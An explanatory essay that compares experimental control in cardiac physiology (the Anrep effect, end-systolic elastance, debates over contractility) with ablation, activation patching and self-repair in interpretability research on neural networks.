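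Removing the heart from the body gives even more control. Monroe, Gamble and colleagues (1972), in *The Anrep Effect Reconsidered*, removed dogs' hearts and kept them alive with blood from a second dog. They destroyed the tissue that conducts impulses from the atria to the ventricles, and paced the ventricles directly. Blood entered the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle, at constant pressure. A separate valve set the peak pressure in the left ventricle, which ejected almost no blood.

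With this arrangement, they could raise the peak pressure from 5 to 100 mmHg in 15 seconds and keep it there. They measured the end-diastolic pressure, which indicated how much stretch the ventricle needed to reach that peak. In 62 control experiments, the end-diastolic pressure rose when the peak pressure was raised, then fell by an average of 7.7 mmHg. The ventricle was producing the same peak pressure with less stretch, so its contractility had apparently risen. This was the Anrep effect, and it occurred in a heart with no nerves and a fixed rate.

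Monroe and colleagues nevertheless suspected that the experiment had left something uncontrolled. Ernest Starling had suggested that the muscle was recovering because its blood supply improved. Later experimenters rejected his idea because the effect persisted when they held coronary flow constant, and Monroe and colleagues found the same in 12 experiments of their own. But constant total flow doesn't ensure that every layer of the wall keeps its share. High pressure inside the ventricle presses hardest on the inner layers and could squeeze the blood out of them.

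The researchers measured each layer's share of the blood by injecting tiny radioactive spheres that lodged in the heart's small vessels. They did this just after the jump in pressure and again four minutes later. In 15 of 17 hearts, the inner layers received a smaller share just after the jump than at the second measurement. The ratio of inner to outer flow averaged 1.47 at first and 1.72 later. An electrode inside the ventricle also recorded changes like those seen when the researchers partly closed a coronary artery.

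Monroe and colleagues then used drugs to widen the coronary vessels before suddenly raising the ventricular pressure. With papaverine, end-diastolic pressure fell by only 0.4 mmHg after the rise, so the Anrep effect had practically disappeared. It also disappeared when they raised the pressure gradually over several minutes. They concluded that a sudden rise in pressure temporarily weakens the inner wall by depriving it of blood, and that the apparent gain in contractility is the wall recovering as its vessels adjust.

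Hearts with a larger shift in blood flow did not have a significantly larger rise in end-diastolic pressure, which fits this explanation less well. Still, Walston and colleagues found similar evidence in awake dogs, where the late gain in strength closely followed the recovery of blood flow to the inner wall. The book chapter *Homeometric Autoregulation* also favours recovery as the explanation of the Anrep effect but accepts the Bowditch effect as a true adaptation.

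Later experiments suggest that recovery explains only part of the effect. Monroe and colleagues argued that isolated strips of muscle, which have no coronary flow, don't show the effect. Researchers have since found a slow rise in force after stretch in such strips, although they disagree about whether to call it the Anrep effect. Reil and colleagues also took single cells from their mouse hearts after raising the afterload. At moderate calcium levels, these cells produced more force than cells from hearts at the lower afterload, so the muscle itself had changed. Recovery and this change in the muscle may both occur when pressure jumps in a whole heart. To separate them, an experimenter has to control the blood supply of each layer, which the five-factor list omits.

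### Reading contractility from a family of loops

Researchers can also isolate contractility by deliberately changing the load and looking for a quantity that stays the same. A plot of the ventricle's pressure against its volume throughout a beat forms a closed loop, with the end of contraction at the upper left corner.

In *Load Independence of the Instantaneous Pressure-Volume Ratio of the Canine Left Ventricle*, Suga, Sagawa and Shoukas (1973) divided the pressure at each moment by the volume above $V_0$:

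$$E(t) = \frac{P(t)}{V(t) - V_0}.$$

This ratio rises as the ventricle contracts and falls as it relaxes. They found that it followed nearly the same course in each beat when they changed preload or afterload, and that adrenaline raised its peak. They therefore proposed the peak as a measure of contractility that doesn't depend on load.

A single loop gives the ratio only if $V_0$ is known, so experimenters usually record a family of loops at different loads. They draw a line through the upper left corners, and its slope is $E_{es}$. For the baseline heart in the earlier calculations, three levels of filling would give these corners:

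| End-diastolic volume (mL) | End-systolic volume (mL) | End-systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 70 | 120 |
| 110 | 60 | 100 |
| 90 | 50 | 80 |

Between the first and last loops, the pressure falls by 40 mmHg and the volume by 20 mL, so the slope is

$$E_{es} = \frac{120 - 80}{70 - 50} = 2 \text{ mmHg/mL}.$$

Extending the line to zero pressure gives a $V_0$ of 10 mL. Dividing pressure by volume in each loop without subtracting $V_0$ would give 1.71, 1.67 and 1.60 mmHg/mL, as if contractility had fallen with filling.

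This method treats contractility as a relationship across many beats, so the load can change as long as contractility stays fixed while it does. If reflexes strengthen the heart halfway through, the corners come from two different lines, and a line drawn through all of them may have a different slope from either. Bombardini notes that such reflexes are hard to prevent in patients.

### How independent of load is the slope?

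Older measures of contractility mostly failed this test. *Influence of acute changes in preload, afterload, contractile state and heart rate* (1976) compared several of them in 14 patients. When a drug raised the peak stress in the ventricle's wall by 44%, the muscle fibres shortened 38% more slowly, so someone relying on that speed would have concluded that the muscle had weakened. The maximum rate at which pressure rises increased by only 2.5% with the drug, but it increased by 8.3% when extra fluid stretched the ventricle, so it partly reflected preload.

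Kass and colleagues (1987) tested many such measures against the end-systolic line in 23 isolated dog ventricles. They made controlled changes to filling and afterload and compared the effects with those of stimulating the muscle. Most measures depended on load to some degree, usually along a curve with a flat stretch. A researcher who tested only loads within that stretch could easily have thought a measure was independent of load.

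The end-systolic line responded less to changes in contractility than most of the other measures, but it stayed relatively steady over a wider range of loads. Researchers who choose it therefore lose some sensitivity but are less likely to mistake a change in load for a change in the muscle.

Other experiments, summarized by Pironet, Desaive and colleagues (2013) in *A multi-scale cardiovascular system model can account for the load-dependence*, have shown that the line does depend on load. The corners often lie on a curve, so the slope depends on which part of the curve the loops cover. The pressure at a given volume is also lower when blood leaves the ventricle faster, so two beats can reach the same volume at different pressures.

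Pironet and colleagues then built a computer model in which the ventricle's force came from simulated sarcomeres. They did not build elastance into the model, and they gave it the same calcium signal in every beat. When they lowered preload or raised afterload, the model produced different end-systolic lines, in good agreement with the animal experiments. Since the calcium signal hadn't changed, the differences came from how the sarcomeres responded to their length and speed of shortening. A change in $E_{es}$ therefore doesn't prove that the calcium supply, which mainly determines contractility, has changed.

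Kato, Himeno and Amano (2024), in *Mathematical analysis of left ventricular elastance with respect to afterload change*, question what the slope measures. They simulated two quantities that are treated as similar in the usual account, in which the ventricle stiffens as it contracts and is stiffest at the end. The first was stiffness in the ordinary sense, the change in pressure that a tiny, instantaneous change in volume would cause. The second was the slope across beats with different loads, measured at the same moment in each beat.

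The two behaved quite differently. The slope fell slightly while the ventricle ejected blood, and it depended on how much force the cells lose as they shorten. If this is right, $E_{es}$ isn't simply the stiffness of the contracting muscle, though it may still be a useful index.

Heart rate also affects the slope. Isolated muscle contracts harder at higher rates, but earlier studies had found that the end-systolic line hardly changed. To try to resolve this contradiction, Maughan, Sunagawa and colleagues (1985), in *Effect of heart rate on the canine end-systolic pressure-volume relationship*, paced six isolated dog hearts at 60 to 200 beats a minute. They recorded at least ten loops at each rate while the coronary pressure stayed constant.

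Average $E_{es}$ rose from 3.5 mmHg/mL at 60 beats a minute to 5.3 at 120, then stayed almost flat, reaching 5.4 at 180 and 5.7 at 200. Studies that covered only the middle of this range could therefore miss the Bowditch effect. Maughan and colleagues suggest that strengthening and weakening influences may cancel out there. At 200 beats a minute, $V_0$ also rose, as it does when part of the heart is short of blood. So although $E_{es}$ is nearly independent of load, it depends on heart rate, and a researcher who uses it still has to pace the heart.

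### Two ways of raising contractility

Even a correct measurement of contractility isn't enough to predict how much more work the heart will do. In *Role of ventriculovascular coupling in cardiac response to increased contractility*, Freeman and Colston (1990) compared pacing with dobutamine in seven dogs. They had implanted sensors at least ten days earlier, so they could measure pressure and volume without reopening the chest. With nerve reflexes blocked by a drug, they briefly closed the venae cavae at each heart rate and measured $E_{es}$ from the resulting pressure-volume loops.

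They also compared stroke work between individual beats that began with nearly the same end-diastolic volume, about 23 mL. Stroke work is the energy that the ventricle transfers to the blood in one beat, and it equals the area inside the loop.

| Condition | $E_{es}$ (mmHg/mL) | $E_a$ (mmHg/mL) | Stroke work (mmHg·mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 beats a minute | 9.7 | 14.2 | 357 |
| 160 beats a minute | 11.7 | 19.6 | 302 |
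| 200 beats a minute | 13.2 | 24.2 | 268 |
| 160 with dobutamine | 37.0 | 16.0 | 641 |
| 200 with dobutamine | 53.0 | 17.7 | 724 |

Pacing from 120 to 200 beats a minute raised average $E_{es}$ by 36%, but stroke work at the same filling fell by 25%. Dobutamine raised both. Freeman and Colston attribute the difference to the load on the ventricle, since pacing raised $E_a$ by 70% and dobutamine lowered it.

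The averages fit this explanation. According to the stroke-volume formula, the ventricle would eject 41% of the blood above $V_0$ at 120 beats a minute and only 35% at 200. If $E_a$ had stayed at its original level, the same rise in $E_{es}$ would have increased the share to 48%. With dobutamine at 200 beats a minute, the share would be 75%.

$E_a$, a measure of afterload, can rise even if the arteries haven't changed. When the heart beats faster, the pressure in the aorta has less time to fall between beats, so the ventricle has to eject against a higher pressure. A physician who paces a heart faster therefore can't assume that $E_a$ will stay fixed.

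Pacing may also have raised contractility in these dogs less than the steeper end-systolic line suggests, which would have left a smaller gain for the higher load to cancel. The volume at which the line reached 100 mmHg stayed at about 23 mL at all three rates, whereas dobutamine lowered it to about 15 mL. With pacing, the line pivoted around the 100 mmHg point, so at that pressure the ventricle emptied no further than before. The maximum rate of pressure rise didn't change significantly with pacing either, and Maughan and colleagues found almost no increase in $E_{es}$ between 120 and 180 beats a minute.

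### Should physiologists keep the word?

Disagreements like this have led some physiologists to doubt that contractility is a single quantity. Blinks and Jewell reviewed its measures in 1972 and thought it unlikely that any simple index would work everywhere. They preferred to describe the muscle's state by how force, length, time and velocity relate to one another. In 1974, Mirsky called for eliminating the term "contractility".

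Muir and Hamlin would keep the word "contractility" for the processes that produce force and velocity. They would call the force "inotropy" and the velocity "clinotropy", an old word they revive.

They separate force from speed of shortening partly because some drugs change one without the other. Omecamtiv mecarbil, for example, raises force by increasing the number of myosin heads that bind strongly, without changing the calcium level or the speed of shortening. Other compounds reduce force without changing the speed. A single number for contractility would not show whether force or speed had changed.

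Kuang and Geloian replied in *Conceptualizing myocardial contractility as an emergent property that characterizes myocardial contraction* (2025) that Muir and Hamlin's definition is insightful but vague. They object to the common idea that contractility is an ability independent of outside factors. The force and speed of heart muscle always depend on its preload, afterload and whatever is changing its calcium. Even the maximum speed of unloaded muscle, which some researchers have treated as a pure measure of contractility, is its speed at one particular afterload, zero.

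They propose three parts instead. Capacity covers the muscle's resources, adaptability covers how it adjusts to changing conditions, and ability is the force and speed it produces. They also warn against judging the muscle by how the whole ventricle performs. If some cells weaken because of a poor blood supply and their neighbours compensate, the heart's output can stay normal.

Kuang and Geloian are right that every measurement of force or speed depends on load, but a property can be independent of load even when its effects aren't. A spring stretches further under a heavier weight, while its stiffness stays the same. $E_{es}$ was an attempt to find such a constant for the heart. Experiments by Kass and colleagues suggest that $E_{es}$ is nearly constant over a limited range of loads, though later evidence of curved and shifting lines shows that it isn't exactly constant.

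Bombardini defends the concept because physicians need to distinguish a change in load from a change in the muscle, however hard that is to measure. Muir and Hamlin give the example of a leaking heart valve, which can reduce the heart's output even when contractility is higher than normal. A drug that strengthened the muscle would not address the leak. Describing force, length, time and velocity separately, as Blinks and Jewell preferred, could also distinguish the two kinds of change, but few patients could have all the necessary measurements. Even the standard method of measuring $E_{es}$ requires a catheter in the ventricle and a way to change the load while recording.

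## What do ablation and activation patching hold fixed?

Ablating a component leaves the prompt, the network's weights and everything the network computed before that component unchanged. The outputs of later components change because the network recomputes them from the altered residual stream. The measured change in the network's output therefore includes these later changes as well as the ablated component's own effect.

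### One ablation, step by step

During an ablation, the network computes as usual up to the chosen head. The researcher then replaces that head's output, and the network uses the replacement to compute new logits.

How much stays fixed depends on where the component is. One of the name mover heads is in the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Ablating it leaves 119 of the other 143 heads unchanged: the 108 in the nine earlier layers and the 11 others in its own layer, which work in parallel with it. The network recomputes the 24 heads in the last two layers and the MLP layers in the last three. Ablating a head in the first layer would leave only the 11 other heads in that layer unchanged. Replacing a head's output only at the final "to" also leaves everything at the earlier words unchanged, because heads take information only from the current position and earlier ones.

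*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of ablation by the value that replaces a component's output. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and a third kind, usually called resample ablation, uses its output on another prompt.

The choice between zero and mean ablation affects what the experiment measures. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Zero ablation removes that vector, which may disrupt later layers that depend on it, even though it carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation leaves the vector in place, so it has no effect.

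In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, likewise warn that zeros can cause disruptions that never occur naturally in the model. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting prompt is available. Resample ablation avoids artificial values, but its result depends on which other prompt the replacement value comes from.

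### Copying between a clean and a corrupted prompt

In activation patching, the researcher makes that choice deliberately by picking two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (clean) and "The Louvre is in" (corrupted). For noising, she copies a component's saved value from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely relative to "Paris". For denoising, she copies in the other direction and checks whether "Rome" becomes more likely.

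| Method | Prompt in the measured run | Value put in |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Original | Zero |
| Mean ablation | Original | Average over many prompts |
| Resample ablation | Original | Value from another prompt |
| Noising | Clean | Value from the corrupted run |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Value from the clean run |

In all five methods, earlier components keep the values that belong to the prompt in the measured run, and the network recomputes later ones.

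Cirillo and colleagues used denoising on a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They copied the output of the first MLP layer from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner into a run on the sound of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network changed its answer. Patching either of the next two MLP layers also changed the answer. The rest of the network was still processing rain when each patch went in, so the output of any one of these three layers was enough to change the answer.

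Denoising a component restores more than that component's own work, because the copied value comes from a clean run and carries the results of the earlier steps in that run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

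Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean value already reflects both words. Denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. A researcher who used only denoising would credit the neuron and overlook the head it normally depends on.

### What a network allows that a heart does not

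Monroe and colleagues had to inject radioactive spheres to find out how blood was distributed in a dog's heart wall, and they could measure each heart only a few times. A researcher can read every activation in a network and repeat a run as often as she likes. The same weights and prompt give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Two methods of ablation can agree more closely than a physiologist could expect of two preparations. A researcher can remove part of a component's output by editing the weights that produce it, or by leaving the weights alone and overwriting the output during the run. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that for a single component the two methods give identical results everywhere in the network, provided that the network recomputes everything downstream. In five small transformers, with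 400 inputs each, the largest difference was 0.0000077 logits, while typical scores were between about 4 and 8 logits.

Setting a value also removes confounding. A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, makes this easy to see. It takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values,

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x,$$

and then the output

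$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

$h_1$ matches the output perfectly when we only observe the network, because the input causes both. But $h_1$ has no effect on the output, because its weight is zero. A researcher can see this by setting $h_1$ to a different value that doesn't depend on the input and checking that the output stays the same.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka distinguish methods that intervene in a network from methods that only observe it. Probing is an observational method in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A probe would recover $x$ from $h_1$ without error. Its success shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it, so observational methods are still open to confounding.

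### Components that normally move together

Components read the same prompt, so their values normally vary together. Changing one alone can produce a combination of values that the network never produces by itself. In the IOI circuit, for instance, all four S-inhibition heads normally reflect the same order of names. If a researcher patches one head with its output from a sentence with the order reversed, the name movers receive conflicting signals that no real sentence would produce.

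Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call activations outside the network's natural range divergent representations. They begin by proving that some patches must produce them. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and all the natural activations for one class of input lie within a circle of radius $r$. Two of them, measured from the centre, are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. If a researcher takes the first number from the first activation and the second number from the second, she gets $(r, r)$, which isn't a natural activation because it lies outside the circle, 1.41 times as far from the centre as the edge.

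The argument works for any shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes, where each number can take any value in its range whatever the others are. With any other shape, some patch will leave the natural range.

Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on trained networks. One adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. Another replaces an activation with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as combinations of a few features. The third, boundless distributed alignment search (Boundless DAS), learns which directions in the activations to patch. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural activations differed from each other. The researchers caution that this doesn't by itself make the methods' conclusions wrong.

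### When unnatural states matter

Some divergence is harmless. In the tiny network, suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches $h_3$ from a run with input 5. The hidden values become $(1, 0, 5)$, which the network never produces without patching, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ always match. But $h_1$ has no effect on the output, so the output is still 5, as it should be. Grant and colleagues describe a similar case in which later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, so an unusual size makes no difference as long as the sign stays the same.

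Divergence does harm when it activates what the researchers call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In a small example they built, a positive score means class A, and natural A inputs activate either unit 1 or unit 2, but never unit 3. They took two activations from class B and added the average difference between the classes to each. Both scores became positive, so the patch appeared to have reproduced the way the network recognises A.

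However, one activation reached its score of 0.25 through unit 1, which natural A inputs also use, while the other reached 0.5 only through unit 3. The changed answer is good evidence that a researcher can push this network towards A, but in the second case it is not evidence of how the network normally gets there. Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

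The example also shows that mean ablation can produce an activation that the network treats quite differently from any of the natural activations being averaged. The two natural A activations score 0.25 and 0.5, but their average scores 0, so the network does not classify it as A.

An unnatural state can also have effects that an experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extended their example with a third class, C, and a context signal. After the patch that activates unit 3, the network answered A when this signal was below 0.75 and C when it was above. Without the patch, no signal below 1 would have led to C. A researcher who tested only weak context signals would have missed the change, and testing every possible context isn't feasible.

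The proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to patch. During learning, it penalizes the patched activation for moving away from a target, the average of natural activations with the properties that the patched one is supposed to have. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate.

In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The directions learned this way also worked better on classes that weren't used to learn them. Across runs, higher divergence was associated with worse performance on such classes and statistically accounted for 73% of the variation in that performance.

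The remedy reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling the two apart. They also stress that less divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. The remedy is of little use to a researcher who zeroes a head, because that experiment has no learning step in which to apply a penalty. Their advice to report how far the altered activations lie from natural ones and to repeat the test in different contexts is more useful in such cases.

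### The dispute over misleading subspace patches

The concern about hidden pathways goes back to 2023. Researchers had begun to patch single directions within a component's activation to try to find exactly where a network stores a property, but Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed through a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

Their tiny network shows how. The input is 1, so the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$, and the researcher patches from a run with input 5, where they are $(5, 0, 5)$. Instead of patching $h_3$, she patches the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ in equal parts. The sum of these two values differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to each. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes

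$$0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5.$$

The output is the same as if she had patched $h_3$, although $h_3$ hasn't changed. The patch took the difference between the prompts from $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output, and changed the output through $h_2$, which is dormant, meaning that it can influence the output but is always zero in normal use. Patching either direction alone would not have changed the output.

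Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in an IOI sentence, and searched an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching the whole layer from a sentence with the names in the other order increased the logit difference by 8%, but patching only the best direction within the layer reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the reduction was only 13.5%, and the disconnected part alone had no effect.

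Patching a part had thus produced a large effect that patching the whole did not. In contrast, a direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part. Patching the full direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, which reversed the average preference between the names, and patching it without the disconnected part still reduced the difference by 127.5%.

MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons at each position but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activity are disconnected from later computation.

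Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They showed that the same test can reject a correct explanation, because it also rejects $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the direction that the tiny network really uses. Patching $h_3$ from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5, but removing its disconnected part lowers the output to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

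Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patches in the MLP layer made the model choose the other name at most 4.2% of the time, compared with about 85% in their own studies of other tasks. They concluded that the patches had failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that changing the logit difference by nearly half is substantial even if the answer rarely changes, because three such components together would change the answer reliably.

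The reply successfully challenges the test, but it does not refute the warning. In $(3, 2, 1)$ the patch has made $h_2$ active, which never happens on a natural input, and an experimenter who looked only at the output would not know. Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and the 2025 paper on divergent representations, which treats activity along a dormant direction as divergent by definition. Comparing the patched direction with its whole component is still a useful check, as the MLP layer in GPT-2 small shows.

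### One activation can carry several properties

Even a natural value can mislead researchers if it carries more information than they intended. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the activations for "The Colosseum is in" may reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a place. Ablating a component removes whichever of these it carries, so a drop in performance doesn't show which one mattered.

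Patching narrows this down, because only what differs between the two prompts can change. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark while holding the language fixed. To test for the language instead, we can copy from an Italian version of the original sentence. Patching misses components that treat both prompts alike, however important they are. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it won't find a component that makes the model answer with the name of a country.

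It is easy to change two properties at once without meaning to. Suppose a researcher starts from an IOI sentence that introduces "John and Mary" and in which John then gives something away. She can corrupt it in several ways:

| Change to the sentence | What differs between the prompts |
|---|---|
| Mary gives instead of John | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| "Mary and John" instead of "John and Mary" | The answer's position, but not its name |
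| A third person, Alice, gives | Whether any name occurs twice |

If a researcher makes Mary the giver and finds that patching a head changes the output, the head might carry information about the answer's name, its position or both. Wang and colleagues had to use separate sets of sentences to establish that the S-inhibition heads' signal came mainly from position.

The patch meets Woodward's requirements for an intervention on the head's output, because the researcher sets that output directly and any effect has to pass through it. But it may not meet them for an intervention on the name's position, because the copied output could also affect the answer through the name itself. The alcohol injection for obstructed hearts had the same flaw, because it changed more than afterload.

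Ablating or patching a single neuron does not reliably hold other factors fixed either, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Cirillo and colleagues describe such a neuron as confounding the causal pathways of all the concepts it encodes. Setting the neuron's value changes all of these concepts together.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Khemais proved that under simple conditions, activation patching and ablation measure different quantities, and neither quantity bounds the other. Researchers often treat them as two ways to measure a component's importance.

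The theorem concerns a choice between two answers, which depends on whether a score $s$ is positive or negative. Each component $i$ adds to the score separately:

$$s(x) = c + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active the component is on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is how much each unit of its activity moves the score, and $c$ stands for everything else, which is constant in this simplified version. Copying component $i$ from prompt $A$ into a run on prompt $B$ changes the score by

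$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)],$$

whereas removing the component from the run on $B$ changes it by

$$-\beta_i\, \alpha_i(B).$$

Patching measures how much a component's output differs between two prompts, and ablation measures how far that output is from zero on one of them.

A case with two identical components shows how far apart the results can be. Let $c$ be 0 and both $\beta$s be 1, and let each component have activity 1 on prompt $A$ and $-0.5$ on prompt $B$. The score is then 2 on $A$ and $-1$ on $B$. The following changes to one component in the run on $B$ give different results:

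| Change to one component | Its new value | Score on $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation (average of $A$ and $B$) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Patching from $A$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Patching either component makes the score positive and so changes the answer, but ablating either one does not. A researcher who only patched would call each component sufficient to produce the other answer, while one who only ablated would call each dispensable, and both would be right about the effect they measured.

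All three interventions in the table change the score by $\beta_i$ times the change from the old value to the new one, which suggests that they differ only in the value they put in. Khemais presents the difference as changing one run versus changing the weights behind every run, but also proves that a weight edit and an overwritten activation give identical results, which supports the simpler reading. Zero ablation and mean ablation put in different values, so they can also give different results.

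The theorem requires only that components add to the residual stream along fixed directions, that the score is a linear function of that stream, and that changing one component leaves all the others unchanged.

To see whether the disagreement occurs in practice, Khemais trained small transformers to look up values in a list of pairs. A marker indicated whether the symbol to look up was the real key or a stand-in that the network first had to translate. Khemais searched one of these networks and found a single MLP layer that was enough to switch it between the two formats. Patching this layer shifted the score by a median of 104% of the difference between the prompts and changed the answer in 85% of cases. After Khemais ablated the same layer through its weights, the network still answered 57% of prompts in the affected format correctly.

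This confirms that the two methods can give different results for the same component. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because Khemais did not check whether each shift matched the predicted amount. It also does not reproduce the example with two interchangeable components, because the search had found only one.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) repeated the comparison on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model not trained for the experiment. In five pairs of sentences, the effects of patching and ablating the same group of components differed by 22% to 85% of the original gap in score. But the experiment patched the corrupted run and ablated the clean one, whereas the theorem compares both methods on the same prompt. The theorem also gives no expected size for these differences, so they show only that the choice of method matters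 in a larger model.

The hardest condition to meet is that other components stay as they were, because a head's output feeds into the MLP layer right after it. In the example with two components, patching and ablation disagree even though nothing responds to the change. In a real network, later components do respond, which adds to the discrepancy. Khemais compared the formula's predictions with the edited networks' behaviour in 39 ablations of one or more components. The more the real score departed from the formula, the less often the formula predicted the right answer (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cut-off that had seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations misclassified 9 of the 39, so the size of the departure doesn't reliably show when to trust the formula.

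## What if other components respond to the ablation?

In language models, later components often compensate for part of the loss that an ablation causes, an effect researchers call self-repair. Ablation can therefore make an important component look minor. It can also make the compensating components look irrelevant if they are ablated while the important one is still intact.

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let the rest of the network respond. If nothing responds, the two effects are the same size.

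### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their IOI circuit for missing heads. Several heads in the circuit do similar jobs, so they suspected they had overlooked some copies of the name movers. They mean-ablated all three name movers, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads were now raising the logit of "Mary". The researchers picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mainly copies the first mention of the subject, and one tracks the subjects of clauses.

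McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger model on a different task. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each layer in turn by replacing its outputs with those it produced on 15 other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost.

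For ablations in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers restored.

Removing a whole layer is drastic, however, and both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, with up to a million tokens per model and models from several families. They defined the repair as

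$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a head that had been helping raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

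### Three ways to make up a loss

The most obvious way is for a later head to take over the missing work, as the backup name movers seem to do.

Repair can also happen when a component that was suppressing the answer suppresses it less. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The measured repair is 0.7, although no component has started to support the answer.

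McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when they ablated earlier layers. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had been pushing the most likely token down and now pushed less. Rushing and Nanda traced part of this reduction to single neurons. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet when they ablated one head, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neuron often differed between prompts.

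The remaining way requires no component to respond at all. Just before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that is left. For a head with no components after it, the change is

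$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. If the logit is 10, the head was contributing 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Magnifying the remaining signal by 2% has repaired almost two fifths of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. They calculated this on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% because some values were extreme. They regard the estimate as a rough guide. Elsewhere they use 30% for a different quantity, normalization's share of the repair.

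The type of ablation matters too. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, substituting an output from other text shrank the divisor on 91% of such tokens, and substituting zero shrank it on all of them.

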